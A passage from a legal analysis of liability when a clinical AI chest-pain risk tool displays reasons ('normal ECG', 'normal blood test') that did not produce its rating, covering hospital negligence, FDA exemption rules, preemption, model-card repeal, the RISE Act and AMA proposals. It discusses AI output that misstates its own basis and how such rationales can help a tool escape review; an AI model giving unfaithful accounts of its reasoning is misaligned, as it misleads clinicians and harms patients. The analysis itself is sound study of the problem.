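Washington was the first state to impose this duty, according to Knobbe Martens' *Medical Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn Expands*. No known ruling elsewhere has adopted or rejected it, and defense lawyers don't expect other states to adopt it. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls the case an outlier, and Yeary (2017) says the majority cited no precedent for a separate duty to hospitals because none existed. Reed Smith's survey of state law cites *Taylor* only in support of the learned intermediary rule.

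However, patients in other states have some support for a similar argument. Under section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), warnings about a prescription drug or device should reach the prescriber and any other health-care provider who can use them to reduce the risk of harm. West Virginia has a very similar statute. A hospital that can switch off a misleading display can clearly reduce that risk. A court would still have to accept that the hospital is a provider and that the tool is a prescription device, even though emergency department software isn't prescribed.

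Weil (2015), a defense-side commentator, thought the argument for warning hospitals was wrong but still took it seriously when *Taylor* was before a lower court. The argument is stronger than usual for surgical robots because hospitals write their own rules on who may use them. Few hospitals are likely to license physicians individually to read a risk score, but they do decide where it appears and what it displays.

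### Liability for the physician's negligence

The man with chest pain can bring a claim against the hospital on two grounds. The first is that a hospital is liable for the negligence of its staff even if it did nothing wrong itself. This claim is easiest to make when the physician is an employee. If the physician is an independent contractor, a patient treated in an emergency department can often still show that the hospital presented the physician as its own. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* gives the example of an emergency physician who misinterprets a sepsis prediction. Patients seek care from the hospital and do not typically choose the physician, so a court could hold the hospital liable.

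On this route, the hospital is liable only if the physician was negligent. If a competent physician would have kept the man for repeat tests, the hospital pays, and the patient doesn't have to prove anything about the anxiety note. If the two normal results justified the discharge, the physician was not negligent and the hospital owes nothing on this route, even if its tool misled the physician. The software is not an employee, so the patient can't argue that the hospital is liable for the software's errors the way it is for an employee's negligence.

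### The hospital's own negligence

The second route does not require a negligent physician. Washington adopted it in *Pedroza v. Bryant* (1984), which made hospitals responsible for the competence of their medical staff, partly to give them a financial reason to check it. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* reports that some legal experts would extend this duty to vetting AI. Hospitals already have to provide safe equipment and train employees to use it.

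The article's example is a blood pressure tool whose developer trained it on young, healthy people. A hospital with mostly older patients could be liable for adopting it unchanged, because guidelines suggest that older adults may benefit from different treatment thresholds. A few questions to the developer would have exposed that mismatch. In the chest-pain case, the patient could criticise four of the hospital's decisions:

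| Decision | What the patient could allege | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | The hospital never asked whether the displayed reasons were faithful | The developer may have had no test results to give |
| Configuring it | The hospital fed in years of old notes and displayed the reasons beside the rating | The developer may have fixed both settings |
| Training staff | Nobody told physicians that the reasons might not explain the rating | The physician may have discharged the man anyway |
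| Monitoring it | The hospital did not check how often low-rated patients had heart attacks | The tool may have been accurate on average |

A hospital's choice of settings can harm patients. In *Lowe*, the hospital itself had chosen the 10:00 default that delayed Michael Taylor's oxygen monitoring. Hospitals can also be sued over upkeep, as in *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Stanford HAI notes that they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software managed administrative functions. A tool that rates heart attack risk is much closer to medical care, so a court might apply malpractice rules to it.

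Courts have been cautious about how much they require hospitals to investigate the products they use. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about defective jaw implants, the appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product the treating physician had selected. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to review the medical literature or monitor its own implant patients. The judges thought such a duty would be unwise if it were expensive and added little to safety, for example if the hospital would be repeating the FDA's work with far less data.

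That reasoning helps the hospital less in the chest-pain case. The hospital selected the tool, which the FDA may never have reviewed, and the hospital's own records are the best evidence of how the tool performs on its patients. But a court is unlikely to expect a hospital to supervise each rating as it appears, because that is the physician's job.

### What a reasonable hospital would check

Before buying the chest-pain tool, a reasonable hospital would ask how often patients rated low-risk went on to have heart attacks, and whether the developer had measured this in similar emergency departments. It would ask which parts of the record the tool reads. It would also ask whether the displayed reasons are terms in the calculation or text that a language model wrote afterwards, since a purchaser can't tell which from a demonstration.

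The hospital could then test faithfulness itself without seeing inside the model. The deletion test only requires changing a record and running the tool again, preferably in a copy of the records system so that altered charts don't affect a real patient's care. Staff should first run some unchanged records several times, because the results would be hard to interpret if the tool's ratings varied for the same record.

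A small test can expose a common fault, but even a larger one can miss a rare fault. If the displayed reasons fail the deletion test in 40% of cases, a random sample of ten ratings has a better than 99% chance of including at least one failure. If an old anxiety note determines one rating in 1,000, a sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including such a case. The patient must show that proper testing would have prevented his injury, so a hospital that skipped all testing might still win if reasonable testing would have missed the anxiety note.

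Some hospitals could not run even the small test, because the developer may not offer a test copy or its licence may forbid altered inputs. A hospital without access also can't read the model's reasoning trace, and it may not notice when the developer replaces the model. A reasonable hospital that can't run the test could ask an outside evaluator to do it, or turn off the displayed reasons.

### When the hospital requires clinicians to use the tool

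The AMA thinks hospitals that require clinicians to use the tool should be responsible for the resulting errors. Under existing law, such a requirement would be useful evidence for the patient, because courts sometimes treat a contractor as an employee if the hospital controls the work closely enough. A rule that every chest-pain patient must have an AI rating before discharge is some evidence of control, though probably not enough alone.

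The requirement also strengthens the claim that the hospital itself was negligent. The physician in *Parker* had chosen the implant, but a physician who must open the chest-pain tool did not choose it and can reasonably assume that somebody checked it. Because the hospital insisted on the rating, it would also find it harder to argue that the rating played no part in care.

But requiring physicians to look at a rating is different from requiring them to follow it. If the chest-pain physician was still free to order another blood test, the physician still had a duty to use medical judgment. Less formal pressure can also matter. If a hospital asks for a written justification when a physician keeps a low-risk patient, but not when the physician sends one home, the patient's lawyer could present that as pressure to discharge.

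Requiring the tool is not negligent in itself. It could be the careful choice if the hospital had good local evidence that the tool caught heart attacks physicians missed. Even then, displaying unfaithful reasons beside the rating would be a separate mistake.

### What hospitals test now

Predictive AI estimates the chance of an outcome such as a heart attack. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used it, according to ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after installation.

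Those figures overstate how thoroughly hospitals test their models. ASTP found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models, so a hospital may have checked its sepsis alert but not its chest-pain tool. The hospitals also reported the figures themselves. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* calls the limited evaluation of models on local data a notable gap.

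*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes survey questions about what share of its predictive AI a hospital has evaluated on its own data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring. None of these three measures covers rationales, so a hospital could answer "all" to each question without knowing whether any displayed rationale was faithful.

The gap may be growing in importance. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that generative AI is now more common in hospitals than predictive AI, based on the newest national survey, which 2,351 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. Generative tools can write fluent reasons for almost anything, so accuracy figures for older risk scores are a poor guide to them.

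The surveys could help either side in court. Where the legal standard is what the average hospital does, a hospital looks careless if it never checked accuracy, but probably looks normal if it never tested faithfulness. The patient would therefore benefit if the court treated choosing software as administration rather than medical care, because administration falls under ordinary negligence, where custom is a weaker defense.

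Hospitals also differ in their resources. Healthcare Dive reports that 56% of rural hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 81% of urban ones. Courts often consider a defendant's circumstances, and a small hospital may be unable to run its own tests. It can still ask for the developer's test results, or decline to display AI explanations that nobody has tested.

Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several entities shared responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. Shared responsibility can bring in more expertise, but it can also mean that a developer's warning reaches the IT department and not the emergency department using the tool. Under *Taylor*, that warning might satisfy the developer's duty to the hospital, and the patient would then have a stronger claim against the hospital for failing to pass it on.

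### What hospitals can demand from developers

Stanford HAI described hospitals in 2024 as being in a buyer's market, because many developers wanted their contracts and their patient data. It recommends that licences require developers to disclose what they assume about the data going into a model, how they validated it and how to audit its performance. For a tool that displays reasons, a hospital could ask for more:

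| Term | What it would do in the chest-pain case |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness test results for the current version | Show how often deleting the displayed reasons leaves the rating unchanged |
| Permission to run altered records | Let the hospital repeat the test on its own patients |
| Logs of the input, version, rating and displayed reasons | Let an expert reconstruct what produced the man's rating |
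| Notice before the model changes | Give the hospital time to repeat its tests |
| Minimum insurance | Make it more likely that the developer can pay what it owes |

A hospital may have difficulty getting notice of changes if the developer licenses its language model from another company. The hospital could ask the developer to keep using a fixed version, or to pass on any notice it receives. A small hospital buying a tool from the company that supplies its whole records system may get none of these terms.

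These terms also create evidence against the hospital. If the developer's results show a 40% failure rate and the hospital keeps displaying the AI's reasons, the patient can show that the hospital knew of the problem and no longer has to argue that it should have known. A hospital may be tempted not to ask for the results, but not asking could itself be negligent, and its staff can't protect patients without them.

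Stanford HAI suggests that hospitals monitor a tool more closely when it is likely to make errors, when people are unlikely to catch them, when the harm could be serious and when an injured patient is likely to win compensation. The chest-pain tool's errors could cause serious harm, and its unfaithful reasons make them harder to catch. Those unfaithful reasons also make a claim harder to prove, which lowers the hospital's legal risk without making the patient safer. A hospital that set its priorities only by expected lawsuits could therefore monitor this tool too little.

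### Malpractice insurance

A hospital also needs to know whether its own insurance would cover the injury. No malpractice insurer's policy terms on AI rationales are known as of December 2026, so the hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a discharge that followed an AI rating, and whether coverage depends on testing or monitoring the tool. If an insurer required faithfulness testing for coverage, hospitals would have a direct financial reason to do it.

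Some developers buy malpractice insurance. Digital Diagnostics has carried it for IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease, and has accepted liability for injuries arising from the system. But IDx-DR makes its diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The developer of an advisory tool has less reason to accept liability, because it can argue that the physician who made the final decision is responsible.

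## The FDA exemption for software whose reasoning clinicians can review

A physician's power to overrule an advisory tool helps the tool's developer in court. It can also keep the tool out of federal safety review, because Congress has exempted some software that lets clinicians check the basis for its recommendations. The chest-pain tool displays two reasons for its rating, so its developer might hope to qualify for the exemption.

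The FDA has long regulated software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), the software industry feared a broad FDA programme to regulate stand-alone medical software and pressed Congress for clarification. Congress responded in December 2016 with section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five categories of software from the legal definition of a device. One category covers some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients' care.

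### The four conditions

The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
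3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the government can still regulate an exempt tool if it finds, after notice and public comment, that the tool would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

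The guidance gives the FDA's reading of the statute and is not legally binding. A developer normally decides for itself whether its product qualifies and can start selling it without asking the agency.

### What the developer must show the clinician

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. It should also list the medical information the tool needs as input, explain why that information matters, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. All of this can go in a manual. The screen should show relevant facts about the individual patient and any gaps, such as a missing or corrupted value. A developer can take another approach if clinicians can still review the basis for the software's recommendations.

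One of the agency's examples is a tool that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It identifies the practice guidelines it applies, describes how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and flags missing information. A clinician could check the options against those guidelines, so the exemption makes sense for a tool like this.

In another example, the FDA does not exempt a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and counts it as a device. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the labelling describes the tool's purpose, users and outputs. But clinicians can't tell which parts of the record it considers, can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients, and have no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The developer could provide that information by adding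 a list of key variables to the screen.

### Whether the displayed basis must be the real one

The most natural reading of the statute is that the reasons a tool displays must be the ones that produced its recommendation. A clinician who reviews reasons that played no part in a recommendation has not reviewed its basis. The FDA's wording supports this reading because it refers to the inputs "used to generate the recommendations" and to how the logic applied to the particular patient. A court could conclude that a tool whose stated reasons did not match its actual reasoning had never qualified for the exemption.

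However, the guidance does not call for checking whether an explanation gives the real basis for the software's recommendation. The only suggested test for the fourth condition is usability testing, which developers may need "in some cases" and which the chest-pain screen could pass. The condition also depends on the software's intended purpose, so a developer that sincerely believed the explanations could argue that it intended clinicians to review the real basis.

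The 2026 revision slightly weakens the agency's position. In 2022 the agency recommended a summary of the tool's logic or methods. It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. It also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most "decision-relevant" information first. That is sensible advice for busy clinicians, but "decision-relevant" is ambiguous. The ECG and the blood test matter most to the physician's decision about the man with chest pain, while the anxiety note matters most for explaining the software's output. A developer could follow the advice in good faith and leave the note off the screen.

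Federal law separately prohibits false or misleading labelling on medical devices, but this is of little use here because it applies only if the tool is a device. To show that an apparently exempt tool is really a device, someone may first have to run the faithfulness test, which the guidance does not include.

The guidance is more useful for catching invented sources, because the FDA wants a tool to identify its sources and make them available to the clinician. In Xu's apixaban example, a clinician who opened the source would have seen that the guideline language was invented.

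### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The 2022 guidance was stricter about the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, thought it imposed limits the statute arguably did not contain. The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29. The agency did not seek public comment before the revision, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size. Gonzalez and Newberger quote the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

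| Feature of the tool | 2022 guidance | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third condition | The FDA may leave it alone, for example if it predicts future cardiovascular events from accepted measurements |
| Gives a single recommendation | Fails the third condition | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions |
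| Supports an urgent decision | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth condition |

When the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules, a tool can still legally be a device, and the agency could later decide to enforce them. For the developer, though, this has much the same immediate effect as an exemption, because the tool can reach hospitals without FDA review.

In 2022 the FDA justified its stricter approach by citing automation bias, arguing that clinicians were more likely to accept a single answer than to accept one option from a list. The current text omits that argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Spitzer's trial, ranked lists misled radiologists more often than single diagnoses did, though that does not show that single answers are safe.

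The agency still takes automation bias seriously in urgent cases. It reasons that clinicians in these cases are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so no explanation would satisfy the fourth condition.

### The chest-pain tool under the four conditions

Whether the tool meets the first condition depends on how it gets its information. It is a device if it analyses the ECG tracing, but it meets the condition if it only reads a written report of a normal ECG and a single blood result from the patient's record. Repeated measurements can count as a pattern, as in the FDA's example of software that analyses a 24-hour series of readings for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.

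The tool probably meets the second condition, because test results and chart notes are medical information. The FDA also says that well-understood and accepted sources should support the information's relevance to patient care. A history of anxiety has some accepted relevance to chest pain, but no accepted source would support letting one old note outweigh everything else. An FDA reviewer could raise that objection only after discovering how much weight the tool gave the note.

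In 2022, a risk rating for heart attack would have failed the third condition outright. The current guidance is more lenient towards a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The chest-pain tool helps a physician decide whether a man may be having a heart attack now, so it is regulated.

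The chest-pain tool also fails the fourth condition, because the decision is urgent. The FDA describes a nearly identical product, which uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results from the patient's record to identify people who may be having a heart attack. The agency classifies that product as a device. The developer therefore should have sought FDA review, even if the displayed reasons had been faithful.

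A developer might try to avoid this result by relabelling the rating as a 30-day risk. The FDA does not say how long after the first 24 hours the "future" begins. But emergency physicians would still use the rating to decide whether to send someone home that day, so the agency would have good grounds to treat the tool as one for urgent decisions. In practice, however, the agency might never examine it.

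### How a rationale can help a tool avoid review

A tool for less urgent decisions has a better chance of qualifying. Suppose the developer sells the same model to family doctors to estimate heart attack risk over the next five years. It reads only written results and notes, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its rating. But if the screen showed only the rating, doctors could not see what had influenced it, which is the same problem the mammogram tool has.

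The developer then adds "normal ECG" and "normal blood test" under the rating. It lists "clinical notes" among the inputs in the manual and describes the validation study. The tool now looks much closer to exempt, although the displayed reasons are no more connected to the rating than before. If old anxiety notes still lower the ratings, the false explanation has helped the developer avoid a review that the product needed.

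The exemption thus gives a developer a reason to display a rationale but very little reason to test whether that rationale is faithful. Testing could even be unwelcome, because few doctors would buy a tool whose screen accurately showed "old note: anxiety" as the main reason, even though that screen would better satisfy the statute.

FDA review would not necessarily solve the problem, because a tool can perform well on average and still give false reasons. Review would at least let the agency ask for evidence about explanations, including a deletion test. As of December 2026, the FDA is not known to have a general requirement for one.

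### What device status does to a lawsuit

Whether the software counts as a device also affects the patient's claims, because a 1976 federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury verdict can count as such a requirement, since the jury finds that the manufacturer's design or warning should have been different. Whether the law blocks a claim depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

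Premarket approval is the most demanding route, and the FDA reserves it mainly for the riskiest devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law blocked his claims about its design and labelling, because the FDA had reviewed the catheter in detail and Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as approved. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

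Most devices that need FDA review take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA had cleared Lora Lohr's pacemaker this way. It later failed, and she needed emergency surgery. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed, reasoning that clearance concerns equivalence more than safety. At the time, the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) application and 1,200 hours reviewing one for premarket approval.

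The dispute is over the "de novo" route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market. IDx-DR, the eye-disease system, took this route in 2018. Manufacturers argue that de novo review should block state claims because the FDA examines safety and effectiveness directly. The agency also sets "special controls", which are requirements for that type of device, such as particular tests or labelling. Patients reply that special controls, unlike premarket approval, usually leave the manufacturer free to choose most of the design. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

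Whether special controls block a patient's claim probably depends on what they require. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), the Ninth Circuit held that detailed FDA rules on tampon warnings about toxic shock syndrome blocked a claim that the manufacturer should have given a different warning, even though tampons had not gone through premarket approval. By analogy, if the FDA prescribed the exact warning beside an AI tool's reasons, a patient might be unable to sue over the lack of a stronger one. A general instruction to validate the software would be much less likely to block a claim that its reasons were false.

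| Status of the tool | FDA review before sale | Effect on the patient's state-law claims |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt software | None | Device preemption does not apply |
| 510(k) clearance | Comparison with an existing device | Most claims can proceed |
| De novo | Direct review of a new type of device | Disputed |
| Premarket approval | Detailed review of the particular device | Blocks many claims |

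The FDA cleared well over 90% of the AI devices on its public list through the 510(k) pathway, so preemption is a smaller obstacle than it might appear for most patients hurt by clinical AI. Ralph's lawyers feared preemption in the TruDi litigation, but developers can't assume that clearance will protect them.

A developer that claims the exemption gives up any chance of a preemption defense. This doesn't make up for the lack of review, because the patient must still prove a defect or negligence, and causation, without any FDA file on the product. The patient also can't sue just because the developer should have sought review, since only the government can enforce the federal device law. He would need a claim under state law, and some states would let him use the failure to seek review as evidence of negligence.

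The patient could use the developer's argument for the exemption as evidence. To qualify, the product had to let physicians review the basis for each recommendation. If the developer then blames the physician for relying on the rating, the patient can reply that the physician did review the basis shown on the screen, and that it was false. The developer would then have to explain how a physician could have reviewed the real basis.

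### Disclosure rules for hospital records systems

Another set of federal rules required some developers to tell hospitals about their predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which surveyed hospitals under the name ASTP, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified systems to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. ONC (2024) added certification requirements for decision support in January 2024.

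From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of the tool, a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, performance and monitoring plans. Developers also had to apply risk management to their predictive tools. The rules applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes.

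ONC has adopted its proposal to remove the model card requirements, though it scaled back other parts of the plan, removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The final rule appeared on October 28, 2026. Most of it, including the model card repeal, takes effect on December 28, so the old requirements remain in the regulations until then.

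According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. These commenters have the better argument, since a purchasing committee can use information that an emergency physician has no time to read.

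ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. But many decision-support tools are outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, only the nondiscrimination rule remains of the two protections ONC named, and it does not address whether an explanation is faithful.

The model cards would have helped the man with chest pain only indirectly, because they covered a tool's data and performance, not whether its displayed reasons had produced its ratings. Still, a card reporting that the tool had been validated only on younger patients, or that it had problems with old notes, could have shown what the developer and the hospital knew. After the repeal, hospitals that want this information will have to require it by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for all 31 attributes at purchase and again with every model update.

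The repeal may also remove a standard that patients could use in court. In *Lowe*, government safety standards were one way to show that a design was inadequate. A patient hurt after December 28 could not argue that a developer had broken the repealed disclosure rule, although the developer would still have a duty to warn under state law.

### The FDA's 2026 consultation

Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled medical devices need a new regulatory framework. The agency has issued a discussion paper with 26 questions about regulating generative AI, according to FDA Law Blog. It also plans guidance on assessing the risks of generative AI devices and the evidence they need.

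AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices. It also opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because hospitals struggle to identify flaws in opaque systems.

AdvaMed's point about risk is reasonable, since a tool that drafts routine summaries does not need the same monitoring as one that helps decide whether to send home a patient with chest pain. But it is a weak argument against testing the higher-risk tool, particularly since a model update can change which facts drive its ratings without changing the reasons it displays. The FDA could ask developers of high-risk tools to repeat a deletion test after major updates.

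Such a requirement would apply only to devices. The five-year risk tool for family doctors could remain exempt by displaying the same two reassuring reasons, unless the FDA decided that untested reasons could not meet the exemption's fourth condition.

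## Laws and proposals that tie liability to disclosure

One recent law and two proposals tie liability for an AI error to what the developer discloses. A bill in the US Senate would protect developers that publish certain documents. The AMA wants laws that protect physicians and require developers to disclose their tools' limitations. A European Union directive, the only one of the three that is already law, favours the patient by requiring courts to presume that a product is defective if its manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

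### The conditions in the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act on June 12, 2025. It would give developers immunity from civil suits over AI errors when a "learned professional", such as a physician, uses the product to serve a client. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) sets four main conditions:

1. Before deployment, the developer publishes a model card describing the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors.
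2. It also publishes the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the hidden system prompt and any guidance for the human raters whose feedback trains the model.
3. It gives professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.
4. It updates the documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode.

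The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. Immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It also does not bar state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or claims about use outside professional work.

A developer that misses the deadline for an update loses its immunity only if the missing update proximately causes a harm after that deadline. The patient would therefore have to show that the update would have changed what happened, much as Dearinger had to show that a stronger drug warning would have.

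In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office explains that, under her bill, professionals would keep the legal duty to verify a system's outputs and stand behind their advice. Lummis argues that the bill isn't blanket immunity because developers must disclose their specifications. Disclosure is a condition of immunity, not a general requirement, so a developer could keep its documents private and risk being held liable in court.

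The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and no later action is known as of December 2026. The effective date in its text, December 1, 2025, has already passed. If Congress does not enact the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

### Whether a model card would have to mention faithfulness

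A patient's lawyer could argue that the bill requires a model card to cover explanations and their faithfulness, although the bill mentions neither. The card must describe the product's limitations and its safeguards against errors, and the definition of an error includes "misleading" output. Displaying a normal ECG as the reason for a rating is misleading in the ordinary sense if the ECG did not affect the rating.

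A model card need only be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. No industry standard for faithfulness exists, so a developer whose competitors publish no deletion tests has a good argument for leaving them out too. The comparison with peers could eventually help patients, though, because if a few competitors began publishing such tests, a developer that did not might lose its immunity.

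The other documents depend on what the developer already knows. The developer must give professionals the "known" limitations, and the 30-day period starts when it "discovers" a failure mode. A developer that has never tested its tool's explanations by deleting a displayed reason and rerunning the tool has nothing to report under either provision.

The model specification might reveal more than the card. Suppose one model produces the chest-pain rating, and a language model then writes the reasons under a hidden instruction to "list two findings that support this rating". Anyone who read that instruction would know that the reasons did not produce the rating. The guidance for raters could be just as revealing if it included an instruction to reward explanations that sound convincing.

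Even a complete specification would not reveal how much weight the tool gives the anxiety note, because the tool learned that weight from data and nobody wrote an instruction about it. A developer that licenses its language model from another company also faces a practical problem, because the bill's definition covers the guidance used in training, which the developer may never have seen.

### The chest-pain case under the RISE Act

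If the bill were law and the developer had published all the required documents, none of which mentioned faithfulness, the man's ordinary product claims would probably fail, because the physician is a learned professional, the man is a client, and both the low rating and the reasons shown for it count as errors. The reasons count because a product also errs when it fails at something it "expressly or implicitly" represents that it can do, and the heading "Reasons for this rating" at least implies that the product can give its reasons.

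He could try to prove that the developer was reckless to sell AI explanations without testing any of them. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that knew the research and did nothing would be more likely to be found liable than one that had never thought about the risk. He could also claim fraud. In a state like Alabama, where an innocent misstatement can count as fraud, the fraud exception might be wider than the bill's sponsors expect.

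The patient's lawyer might also argue that the immunity never applied, because a learned professional must be someone who "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools" and this physician simply accepted the rating. But the physician opened the ECG and the blood test, and a court would probably count that as judgment. The argument would also put the parties in unusual positions at trial, since the developer would defend the physician's care while the patient tried to prove that the physician had exercised none.

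The bill would leave the claims against the physician and the hospital in place. Lummis argues that professionals should remain responsible because they can verify what a tool tells them, but the chest-pain physician could not verify that the displayed reasons were the real ones.

A hospital might also obtain immunity, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies an AI product or makes it available under their own name. A hospital that adapted the chest-pain tool and published the documents could argue that it was immune. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to rely on the malpractice claim.

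### The AMA's proposal to protect physicians

In November 2026, by contrast, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. Developers and vendors would be responsible instead, as would hospitals, health systems or insurers that require the use of a particular product. The AMA also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data and to carry adequate liability insurance.

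In an issue brief from late October, the AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. A law that made developers liable would achieve little if these clauses let them pass the cost back to their customers.

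The AMA has lobbied on AI disclosure and liability for some time, and its trustees approved principles on both in November 2023, according to an AMA board report. In a brief on state policy, the AMA raises the question of liability for not using AI as well as for using it. Bernstein's experiments lend some support to the concern about not using AI, because mock jurors were hardest on radiologists who overruled a correct AI alarm.

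### What "used as intended" would mean

The protection depends on how a court decides what use the developer intended. The chest-pain physician read the rating, checked both reasons and made a decision, which is what the screen's design seems to encourage. The developer would cite its manual, which tells physicians not to rely on the rating when deciding whether to discharge someone. If a court considered only the manual, a developer could describe an intended use so cautious that no busy physician could follow it. A fair law would also have to consider how the developer designed and sold the tool.

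It is also unclear what should happen when the physician made a separate mistake. If any competent physician would have kept the man for repeat tests, following the tool's instructions is a poor reason to excuse this one for not doing so. A physician can use a tool as intended and still neglect the patient. The best version of the AMA's idea would protect physicians only from faults in the tool that they could not reasonably have discovered. That protection would cover the anxiety note but not the missed repeat test.

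Such a limited protection might add little to negligence law, but it could matter if juries blame physicians anyway or if it lets judges dismiss claims early.

The rule on compulsory tools would help the man if the hospital required an AI rating before every chest-pain discharge. The hospital would then be liable for the tool's harmful errors, and he might not need to prove that it had chosen the tool carelessly. Hospitals could respond by calling the tool optional while pressing staff to use it. A legislature could prevent this by treating strong pressure as a requirement.

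### What developers would have to disclose to physicians

The AMA's call for "performance data" has the same gap as the RISE Act. A developer could disclose how often patients rated low-risk had heart attacks without testing whether the reasons its tool displayed were the ones that produced the rating. The AMA's proposal would require disclosure rather than reward it with immunity, as the RISE Act would.

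An earlier policy is more relevant to misleading explanations. In June 2026 the AMA agreed to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence attribution, evaluation, validation and transparency in decision-support tools. *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* (Pierce, 2026) adds explainability to that list. Evidence attribution, which means linking advice to its sources, would help a physician catch invented guidelines.

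Requiring explainability is riskier. A standard that only required every tool to display reasons would produce more screens like the one in the chest-pain case. One that also required a faithfulness test could be very useful in court, since Lowe's experts relied on voluntary usability standards. It would also give the RISE Act's model card an industry standard to meet.

### Hospitals, developers and patients

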